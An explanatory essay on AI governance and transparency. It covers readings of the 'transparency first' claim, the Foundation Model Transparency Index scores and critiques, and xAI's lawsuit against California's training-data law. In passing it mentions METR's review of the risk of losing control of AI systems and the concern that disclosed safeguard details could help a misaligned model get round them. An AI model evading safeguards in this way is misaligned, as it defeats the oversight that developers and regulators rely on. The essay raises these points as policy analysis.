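# Whether AI Governance Needs Transparency and Open Evaluation First

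## What the claim says and how a case can test it

AI governance consists of the laws, contracts, court decisions and company rules that guide how developers build and use AI systems. A common claim is that none of this can work until developers publish what their models can do, how they trained them and how the models scored on tests. Researchers, some companies and legislators hold this view. In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican US senators proposed a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Congress has not yet passed any such proposal, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, though California already requires large developers to publish their safety rules. Opponents argue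 that publication endangers security, gives away trade secrets, invites gaming or changes nothing, or that regulators can get the information they need without making it public.

In this dispute, transparency means that someone outside the company can get information about an AI system or its developer. The developer may publish the information, or report it confidentially to a regulator, auditor or evaluator who is not allowed to publish it. An evaluation is open if the tester publishes its methods and results, or if outsiders can run it themselves. It is closed if the developer or a partner it chooses runs it and withholds some or all of the tasks, methods or results. A precondition is something governance cannot work without, rather than something that only helps.

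### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some laws define this group by revenue and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Outsiders lack some of the information in each of the three categories set out in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026): upstream (what goes into a model), the model itself, and downstream (what happens once people use it).

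A developer knows whether it collected its training data from the web, licensed it from a vendor or paid people to produce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists what depends on the source: whether the owners consented, whether the data includes child sexual abuse material, whether an attacker could have tampered with it, and whether one company has exclusive use of a source. The developer is also best placed to find out whether the data included questions from a well-known test, a problem called contamination that can make a high score on that test worthless.

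The public usually gets its information about a model from a system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers cannot see which tests the developer ran but left out. If an outside organisation did some of the testing, readers may not learn how long it had access, whether the developer paid it or what its contract stops it from saying.

Once a model is in use, a developer that runs it on its own servers can see how people use it and hears of incidents early. This advantage is smaller for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can't see how people use the downloaded copies either.

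Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, is the part that outsiders see least. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should disclose how long a model works before a human steers it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who has access, and how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models. Companies disclose only fragments of information. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has revealed that staff who used its Mythos Preview model became four times as productive on average, but outsiders cannot learn from that number alone how much of the work anyone checked.

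Even an evaluator that companies have let in gets only part of the information. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines the developer's evidence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher describes having just run a review of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. Each question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, the companies could redact at their discretion, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material.

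The gap makes it hard for a legislator to tell whether a rule would add anything. If developers already test their models for help with biological weapons and hold back the ones that fail, a statute requiring this would add little but paperwork. If they don't, the lack of a statute is dangerous, but outsiders can't always tell which is the case. A buyer, such as a hospital or a government department, has to judge a product whose main component another company built, and may not even know which model the product uses. Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why governments in particular need the information: designing policy, procurement, and deciding where to send a limited number of enforcement staff.

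A court has to decide, after an injury, what the developer knew and whether it took reasonable care, and it can't order the company to hand over documents until somebody has sued. Strauss, in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It’s a Market in Need of Disclosure*, wants to model AI disclosure on the reports that companies owe their shareholders, partly because investors, courts and boards already understand such reports.

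### Four readings of the claim

"Governance needs transparency first" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

- (a) Public disclosure is necessary for any governance.
- (b) Someone independent of the developer must have the information, whether or not the public has it.
- (c) Publication helps, but other arrangements can replace it.
- (d) Publication is enough by itself.

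Reading (a) has defenders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that democratic deliberation on AI is "simply impossible" while the public, and many experts, do not know what the companies are building. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote it, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, although they disagreed about the bill that Newsom vetoed. Their argument is about legitimacy at least as much as results. They think citizens ought to shape the rules but cannot do so for something they have never heard of, so somebody has to tell them. Kwon (2025) reasons in much the same way in *Democracy in the Dark*. A regulator who kept AI safe in complete secrecy would not satisfy these writers, because they object to the secrecy itself. Cases can test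 only the practical half of (a), that governance without publication does not work.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 fits (b). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, or 60 with an extension. The review does not depend on the public learning anything. Charnock and colleagues sound closer to (a) when they call transparency about internal use "likely a prerequisite" for effective policy, but they mostly recommend (b), with summaries for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

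The METR researcher leans towards (c). They would like nearly all AI research to be open to everyone. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets out this option. But the researcher expects to have to settle for third-party audits, and thinks these can achieve a lot. An audit is an independent check of whether a company did what a law or its own rules require. Hardly anyone defends (d) outright, but it matters because a law that requires publication and provides for nothing afterwards depends on it.

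One case of working governance without publication refutes (a), and one case of full publication without effect refutes (d). Both tests depend on what "working" and "full" mean. A case shows governance working when someone with power over a developer learned a fact and, as a result, the developer repaired, delayed, withdrew or paid for something. An informed decision to leave the developer alone should count too, but it is much harder to recognise. Publication is full enough to test (d) when the published material contained the fact that mattered, even if the company withheld other things. Without such definitions, a defender of (a) can always reply that the governance was not real, and a defender of (d) that publishing slightly more would have worked.

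One possible counterexample to (a) comes from outside AI. NASA runs a system for the US aviation regulator that collects confidential reports of safety incidents, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as an example of how to encourage people to report. However, it would be a poor counterexample if accepted without closer examination.

An agency that collects such reports can still publish summaries of them. Pilots and regulators both want fewer crashes. Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting systems may work best when the two sides share an interest like this, and that an AI developer with an embarrassing incident may not share the regulator's interest.

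Refuting (b) would require a case in which a developer governed itself well while nobody outside had the information. Without that information, though, nobody outside could confirm that things went well. Such a case could surface only afterwards, through a court file or a former employee. So (b) will probably survive almost any set of cases, and it seems strong partly because it is hard to refute.

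In (c), "helps" is a claim about what usually happens, so a run of disappointing disclosures would refute it, but a single one would not. "Can be replaced" fails if regulators, auditors or evaluators had the information to do some job but did not do it until the public had the information too. Claim (a) entails (b), because if everyone knows something, some independent person knows it. A private test that leads to a repair counts against (a) but in favour of (b).

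### The argument for disclosing first

Bommasani and colleagues begin with the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the work of 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI advances faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. A legislature that acts early may pass useless or unnecessary rules, while one that waits may have no time to prevent harm if capabilities jump suddenly. In *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) state the first danger more strongly, warning that premature rules may entrench bad policy.

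Disclosure is the proposed solution. Developers know most about their models and have already produced much of the information for their own purposes, so a duty to share it burdens them comparatively little. It also requires the state to take hardly any position on how dangerous AI is. The disclosures then help legislators decide whether to impose heavier rules. Bommasani and colleagues often want developers to inform the public and not just an agency, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harm first and governments are short of resources. They also expect companies to compete on safety once outsiders can compare them. Since a developer may be wrong or dishonest about its own product, they want outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and an incident-reporting system alongside the published documents.

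The history cited in support is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while telling the public that the matter was uncertain. Lawsuits eventually forced them to release the evidence, and a 1998 settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But independent researchers had published strong evidence of the link with lung cancer in the 1950s, and the first regulation, in 1966, required only one mild sentence on the packet. This history counts against (d) at least as much as it supports (a).

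The oil industry is a weaker example still. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But the internal findings agreed with independent academic projections. Disclosure would have exposed the company's bad faith, which has some political value, but it would probably not have told governments much about the climate that they could not already learn from academics.

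Bommasani and colleagues reject (d), calling transparency necessary but insufficient. They are less definite about (a). They describe transparency as "a fundamental prerequisite" of accountability, but allow that a government agency or a certified auditor may be the right audience for some purposes. This amounts to (b) with a strong preference for publication. Timing is the weak point in their way out of the dilemma, because evidence helps only if it arrives before the jump in capabilities and somebody then has the power to act on it.

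*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published by the frontier developer Anthropic three weeks after the California Report, outlines a law based on much the same idea. The law would cover only the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each company would write a safety framework containing its own rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework would cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and the harm that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could do on its own. The company would publish the framework, certify that it was complying, and publish a system card when it deployed a model. It could redact sensitive material from both documents. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing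 whistleblower laws would protect an employee who reported the lie.

Anthropic presented this as an interim step. It argued that agreed standards for safety and testing might take years, that rigid government rules would go out of date within months, and that the disclosures could help policymakers find out whether they needed further regulation at all. It also argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish voluntarily. Anthropic had little to lose, since it already had a framework of the kind it described. The outline contained no outside check on the certificate, so the public would have to rely on the developer's word unless an employee spoke up.

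Anthropic has since asked for more than transparency. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would still require developers to publish what they find, but would also make them answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* extends that authority to blocking dangerous deployments. The business website Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would add regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

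### Four objections

The security objection comes mainly from developers. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* lists safety and security among the reasons they may give for limiting transparency. The objection concerns information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, grant that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get round them. Gottheimer makes a related argument about testing. He thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The METR researcher concedes that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China if all research were opened up.

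Developers also object that transparency would expose trade secrets, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument in a lawsuit against California. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. How a company chose its data or divides its computing power may well qualify. Charnock and colleagues mention another drawback, which affects everyone. If a company reveals that it has shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to speed up as well.

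People who build tests know the gaming objection best. A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises the score without improving the ability being tested. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions the testers keep secret, but this gives up some openness to get a meaningful result. Companies can also game written disclosures by choosing what to report and how to phrase it. Several people who commented on the draft of the California Report asked for attention to the incentives that affect the quality of what companies disclose.

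People who have studied disclosure in other fields think it often changes nothing. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham responded to the voluntary commitments that President Biden had obtained from seven AI companies. She pointed to long experience with disclosure rules, few of which are easy to design so that they reduce a risk. She thinks such rules can help, given years of sustained effort. Other scholars are harsher and speak of "transparency washing", in which pursuing disclosure replaces more substantial reform.

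### Five questions for every case

The readings and the objections are general, and a case is a particular company, document and date. Five questions connect them:

1. What did the developer disclose?
2. To whom did it disclose this?
3. Who could check it?
4. What followed?
5. Was the same result possible without publication?

The company may have disclosed nothing, and the facts may have come from a leak, a lawsuit or someone else's test. Asking who received the information separates public disclosure from confidential reporting, which people tend to lump together when they call a company transparent. Checking the information requires access as well as permission to read it. Reproducing a test score, for example, requires both the test and the model. Press coverage counts as governance only if it led a regulator, a customer, a court or the company itself to act. The order of events also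 matters, because a disclosure cannot have caused a decision that came before it.

The hardest question to settle is whether the same result was possible without publication, since nobody can rerun a case with the documents kept private. Knowing who received the information, and when, still narrows the answer. If a regulator had the fact before the public did and acted on it, publication was not needed for that result. If the regulator had the fact but did nothing until the newspapers had it too, the private channel existed and failed, which is evidence against (c). If no private channel existed, the case can show that publication worked, but not whether a well-informed regulator would have done as well.

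## What companies disclose voluntarily, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures it

OpenAI published the long *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) when it released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The report states that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but it omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. On these points, it discloses only that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it using human feedback. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without specifying which reason applied to which omission.

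Although OpenAI withheld some information about GPT-4, it published a system card about the model's risks and estimated how many questions from each exam were in its training data. It also planned to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That plan is close to reading (b), but OpenAI did not name the third parties or set a date.

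Seven months later, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on how much they disclose. A foundation model is a large general model that companies adapt for many products. The researchers wanted to bring data to a muddled debate and push developers to disclose more. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leads, also co-wrote the California Report.

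### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them are upstream and cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, compute and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 are downstream and cover use, company policies and monitoring after release. A developer earns the same one point for disclosing how much water it used in training as for reporting a risk evaluation on the day of release.

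One indicator covers a model's capabilities. In 2023 and 2024, a developer earned the point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tightened the rule in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* because they thought it useless to learn that a language model was capable of "text generation". A developer now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the stage when it refines a model already trained on most of its data. A list of the model's strengths no longer earns the point, because readers can't tell whether the developer built them in deliberately. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point under the new rule.

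Other rules are more lenient. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. It still gets the point if it admits this and names the cloud company that does know, although outsiders then learn only whom to ask. If a contract forbids the disclosure, the team usually awards the point as long as the developer is clear about the contract.

For the first edition, the team searched for information companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports on all 100 indicators. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports. The team prepared reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members then separately scored each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

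Companies could contest their provisional scores. Each had a week to respond, and many then exchanged long emails or met with the index team. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

Companies score points for making sufficiently specific statements, whether or not the statements are true. IBM, for example, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million. Wan and colleagues value this disclosure highly, partly because outsiders find such a figure very hard to estimate, but that also makes it hard for them to check.

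### The 2025 results

The average score on the index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Developers have since replaced most of the models it covers, so its scores describe company practice in 2025.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Who wrote the report | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Open |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Closed |
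| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | Closed |
| Google | 41 | Company | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | Index team | Closed |

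Companies disclosed little about their training data and compute, which OpenAI had also withheld in 2023. On average, they earned 15 per cent of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, 26 per cent for compute and 25 per cent for usage. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points, and the developers whose models probably took the most compute disclosed the least about it. Companies scored much higher, at 69 per cent, for disclosing their rules for users, which they have to write anyway and which may help them in court.

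Companies are also selective in what they disclose about testing. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. Wan and colleagues suspect that this is because capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results expose the company to lawsuits. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers could not rule out that models had been trained on test material.

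Companies now explain more often why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google argued that details of its data could help attackers poison it (plant harmful material in it), and that compute figures, combined with other facts, could expose trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier. Competition and safety were also OpenAI's two reasons in 2023, but Google connects them to particular facts.

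Companies could cite security to withhold more than it justifies. Eight companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level of detail reduces security little or not at all. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing on the subject, and the index prompted some of the new disclosures.

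### How much of the fall is real

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, interprets the lower average score as a decline in the industry's transparency. The averages are weak evidence for this, because the index team changed its method both when the average rose and when it fell.

The rise in 2024 came when companies began to write their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of this information was substantial, such as the amount of compute used to build a model, while other disclosures were less so, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data. The public learned more in 2024 largely because companies had been asked for the information.

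In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Stricter indicators lower scores even if companies disclose the same information as before. The list of companies also changed, and the four scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions lost only about five or six points on average, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. Among these nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and the French developer Mistral lost 37.

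The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the others. Wan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to facts that the team could not have found by searching. But on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or terms of use, companies without reports averaged 3.5 points and companies with reports 4.6, so the companies that did not take part were probably more secretive to begin with. Writing a report doesn't guarantee a good score either, and Anthropic scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta without writing one.

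Individual answers give better evidence of decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process), along with the energy and compute it had used. It disclosed none of this for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta, which had disclosed the type and number of its chips, now gave only the type and the total hours they ran. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2. These examples don't show how much transparency has declined across the whole industry. The six companies in all three editions rose from an average of about 36 in the first to 43 in the third, though on different questions. There is good evidence that some leading developers have become more secretive, but not that transparency fell by 17 points.

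### What a high score is worth

Later in the month that the first edition came out, Lambert, Gyges and two colleagues at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, attacked the whole approach. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), they argued that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They had a stake in the index because they, or institutions they had ties to, had helped build BLOOM-Z, an open model that it scored.

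The EleutherAI critics' best example was GPT-4. The index team gave it 48 points, including half of those for methods and basic model properties, which OpenAI had refused to describe. The critics thought it deserved zero from a researcher's point of view. By their count, access to a model's weights and training data was worth three points out of 100. BLOOM-Z lost points on questions that make sense only for a company running a paid service, such as how many people the model affects, which the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot know. The index also gave it no credit for some information that was in its paper. The critics rescored BLOOM-Z at 85, when the highest official score that year was 54.

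In correspondence, the index team replied that a developer who releases weights scores on six indicators, not one. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing any weights. The team also offered to award points on user data to developers who disclosed that they did not store or sell it. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in writing everything they might be suspected of.

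The index now addresses some of the critics' objections. Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions rewarded disclosures that were not useful, and they now accept a test as reproducible only if its code and prompts are published. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI's o3 scores zero on basic information about the model, roughly the result the critics had wanted for GPT-4. The problem of overlooked documents is harder to fix. In 2025 the AI agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. The team used both sets of findings, but if specialists miss this much, ordinary customers will miss more.

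The critics also predicted that companies would hire people to write documents to the checklist. IBM's score of 95 gives this some support, since almost all its answers copy the format of the sample answers the team had handed out. The Stanford centre that houses the index also has partnerships with IBM and Google, though the team states that these did not affect the scores. But even if IBM wrote to the checklist, its answers gave the public specific information, such as the breakdown of the $10 million into $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final pre-training run and post-training.

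A company can score well on the index without being safe. For example, it earns a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, however high it sets that level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety in a separate index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company got more than a C+ and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments.

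The total score also doesn't show whether people got the information they needed. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first decide whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope. Their example is a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse of its models, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic wrote it to help governments, security teams and rival developers recognise similar threats. The 2025 index has only one indicator on whether a developer discloses misuse, so a report like this adds little to a score even if it is more useful than a dozen other disclosures.

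### Market pressure and government decisions

No law would be needed if customers wanted disclosure badly enough, and some apparently do. The three top-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Those three and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses but scored much lower, averaged 68, compared with 30 for developers that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. A person chatting with a model can do little with that information.

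IBM and Writer also show that a company can publish its compute and costs and stay in business, but OpenAI or Google might lose more by doing so. A $10 million model is far from the frontier, and the details of how it was built are presumably worth less to a competitor. The companies with the most valuable secrets may face the strongest commercial pressure to keep them, and their models are also the ones governments worry about most.

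Five of those companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a high one. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits the scores. Public ranking does seem to add some pressure, given how much companies published in 2024 after the team asked them. But by 2025 Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and one company that declined said its team was too busy. Voluntary disclosure looks unreliable even when a company only has to fill in a form, and it is least complete on data and compute.

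It is harder to find a decision that anyone made because of the index. Wan and colleagues, who produce the index, claim that the 2023 edition influenced the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. Their claims are plausible, if only because Bommasani also helped to write the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU rules. But he might have had that influence through his expertise, even without publishing any scores.

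FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a bill of this kind from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Mike Lawler, who is also behind the proposal for confidential reviews before release. The bill would require developers to publish summaries of their training data and details of their compute, both of which the index covers. This overlap proves little, because almost anyone drafting such a bill would probably include them.

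Neither is a case of working governance, because nothing anyone learned forced a developer to change course. Nobody has pointed to a fact in IBM's near-complete disclosure that called for action, so the disclosure does not refute reading (d), that publication is enough by itself.

If the index did influence legislators, it was probably by showing what companies would not disclose. Legislators could write a rule requiring companies to disclose their training data without knowing what was in it. This counts against the idea that governments have to wait for disclosure before they can legislate, though they may still need the information to write other kinds of rules. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores from 2026 onwards. Companies have been secretive about data in every edition so far, so the next one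 should give some indication of what a legal duty can achieve beyond the effect of the index alone.

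## Training data disclosure and trade secrets in xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. Companies had disclosed very little about this data while disclosure was voluntary. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and had one of the two lowest scores in the 2025 transparency index, wants the courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it.

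### What AB 2013 asks for

The law applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, even if it is free. It sets no minimum company size and has no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). A small firm that downloads a model and trains it further can therefore have the same duty as OpenAI. Developers must post the documentation on their own websites before releasing a system and before each substantial update. The duty also covers systems released since the start of 2022, including ones no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The law exempts systems used only for security, systems used only to operate aircraft, and systems built for national security or defence that are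 available only to federal bodies.

The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. For six of them, the developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (which may be a range), their types, when the developer collected the data, and when it first used the data. The other six may need little more than a yes or no: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, whether it contains personal information, whether it contains aggregate consumer information, whether the developer cleaned or processed it (and why), and whether the developer used synthetic data, which AI models generate. Developers don't have to list individual works.

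Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who sponsored the bill, wanted consumers to be able to compare systems and decide how far to trust them, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own, as Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. Popular AI reports that legislative staff expected the state to rely on its general unfair competition law, and that the state Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. When xAI pressed for an injunction in March, it complained that California had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the disclosure law, as Weld reported in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

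### Three constitutional claims and the judge's answers

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would protect it from enforcement while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI's first claim rests on the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court has held that this protection extends to trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It added that its mixture of public and private data would be valuable even to a rival that could find the public ingredients itself. Because the law protects only secrets that the owner tries to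 keep, xAI also described its precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and access that expires when a project no longer needs it. xAI argued that forced publication would end its power to keep others out, which is the whole value of a secret, and that the state offered nothing in return.

The motion illustrates this with legal data. Many developers might train on the websites of federal and state courts, while a few might also use less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia or the Government Publishing Office. Those few would have an advantage until their competitors found out about the extra sources.

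Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's account "generalized" and "abstract". The company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The Justia example fits that description, because xAI did not claim to have used Justia.

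xAI could answer the judge's demand without describing its secrets in a public court file, which would destroy them, because courts can accept sensitive evidence under seal. The judge and the other side see sealed evidence, but the public does not. xAI itself cited protective orders that courts have issued for AI training data, including in a lawsuit against OpenAI, to show that the data is valuable. These orders also show that courts already have a confidential way to handle such information, though an outsider has to sue before using it.

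xAI's second claim is that California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. It accused the state of trying to influence what its models say by targeting the data that goes into them, and asked for strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It also argued that consumers care about how well a model performs, so that only competitors would have any use for details of the data.

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing between products. He therefore applied a milder test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He doubted that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. Before relying on a model, for example, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure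 Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a law blog, reproduces much of his reasoning.

xAI's third claim is that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how general a "high-level summary" may be, so a cautious developer would have to reveal too much. Bernal replied that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

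The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, if evidence showed that general summaries hardly help consumers or that California could achieve its aim by requiring less disclosure. He also wanted to know more about whether the law treats data used for "training" differently from data used for "development". xAI can still try to prove that it has a specific trade secret.

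The two sides are closer on the property claim than their language suggests. xAI says in a footnote to its motion that it had already published a limited disclosure as a precaution, and that this reveals none of its trade secrets. It fears that California will find the disclosure inadequate and demand more. California's lawyers answer that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. So both sides accept that a vague summary would not reveal xAI's trade secrets. They disagree about how much more the state may ask for, which California has not yet specified.

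### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward and was not enough to justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported.

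The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and appeared sceptical of xAI, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Judge Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. By 28 November the court had published no decision. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The law remains in force for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

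The climate precedent helps California less than it seems to. Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the court also found that requirements to report supply chain emissions and climate-related financial risks probably violated the First Amendment, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). A training data summary looks more like the requirement the court allowed, because the developer reports facts about how it made its own product. A requirement that developers assess the biases in their data might be more vulnerable, since it would call for judgement as well as facts.

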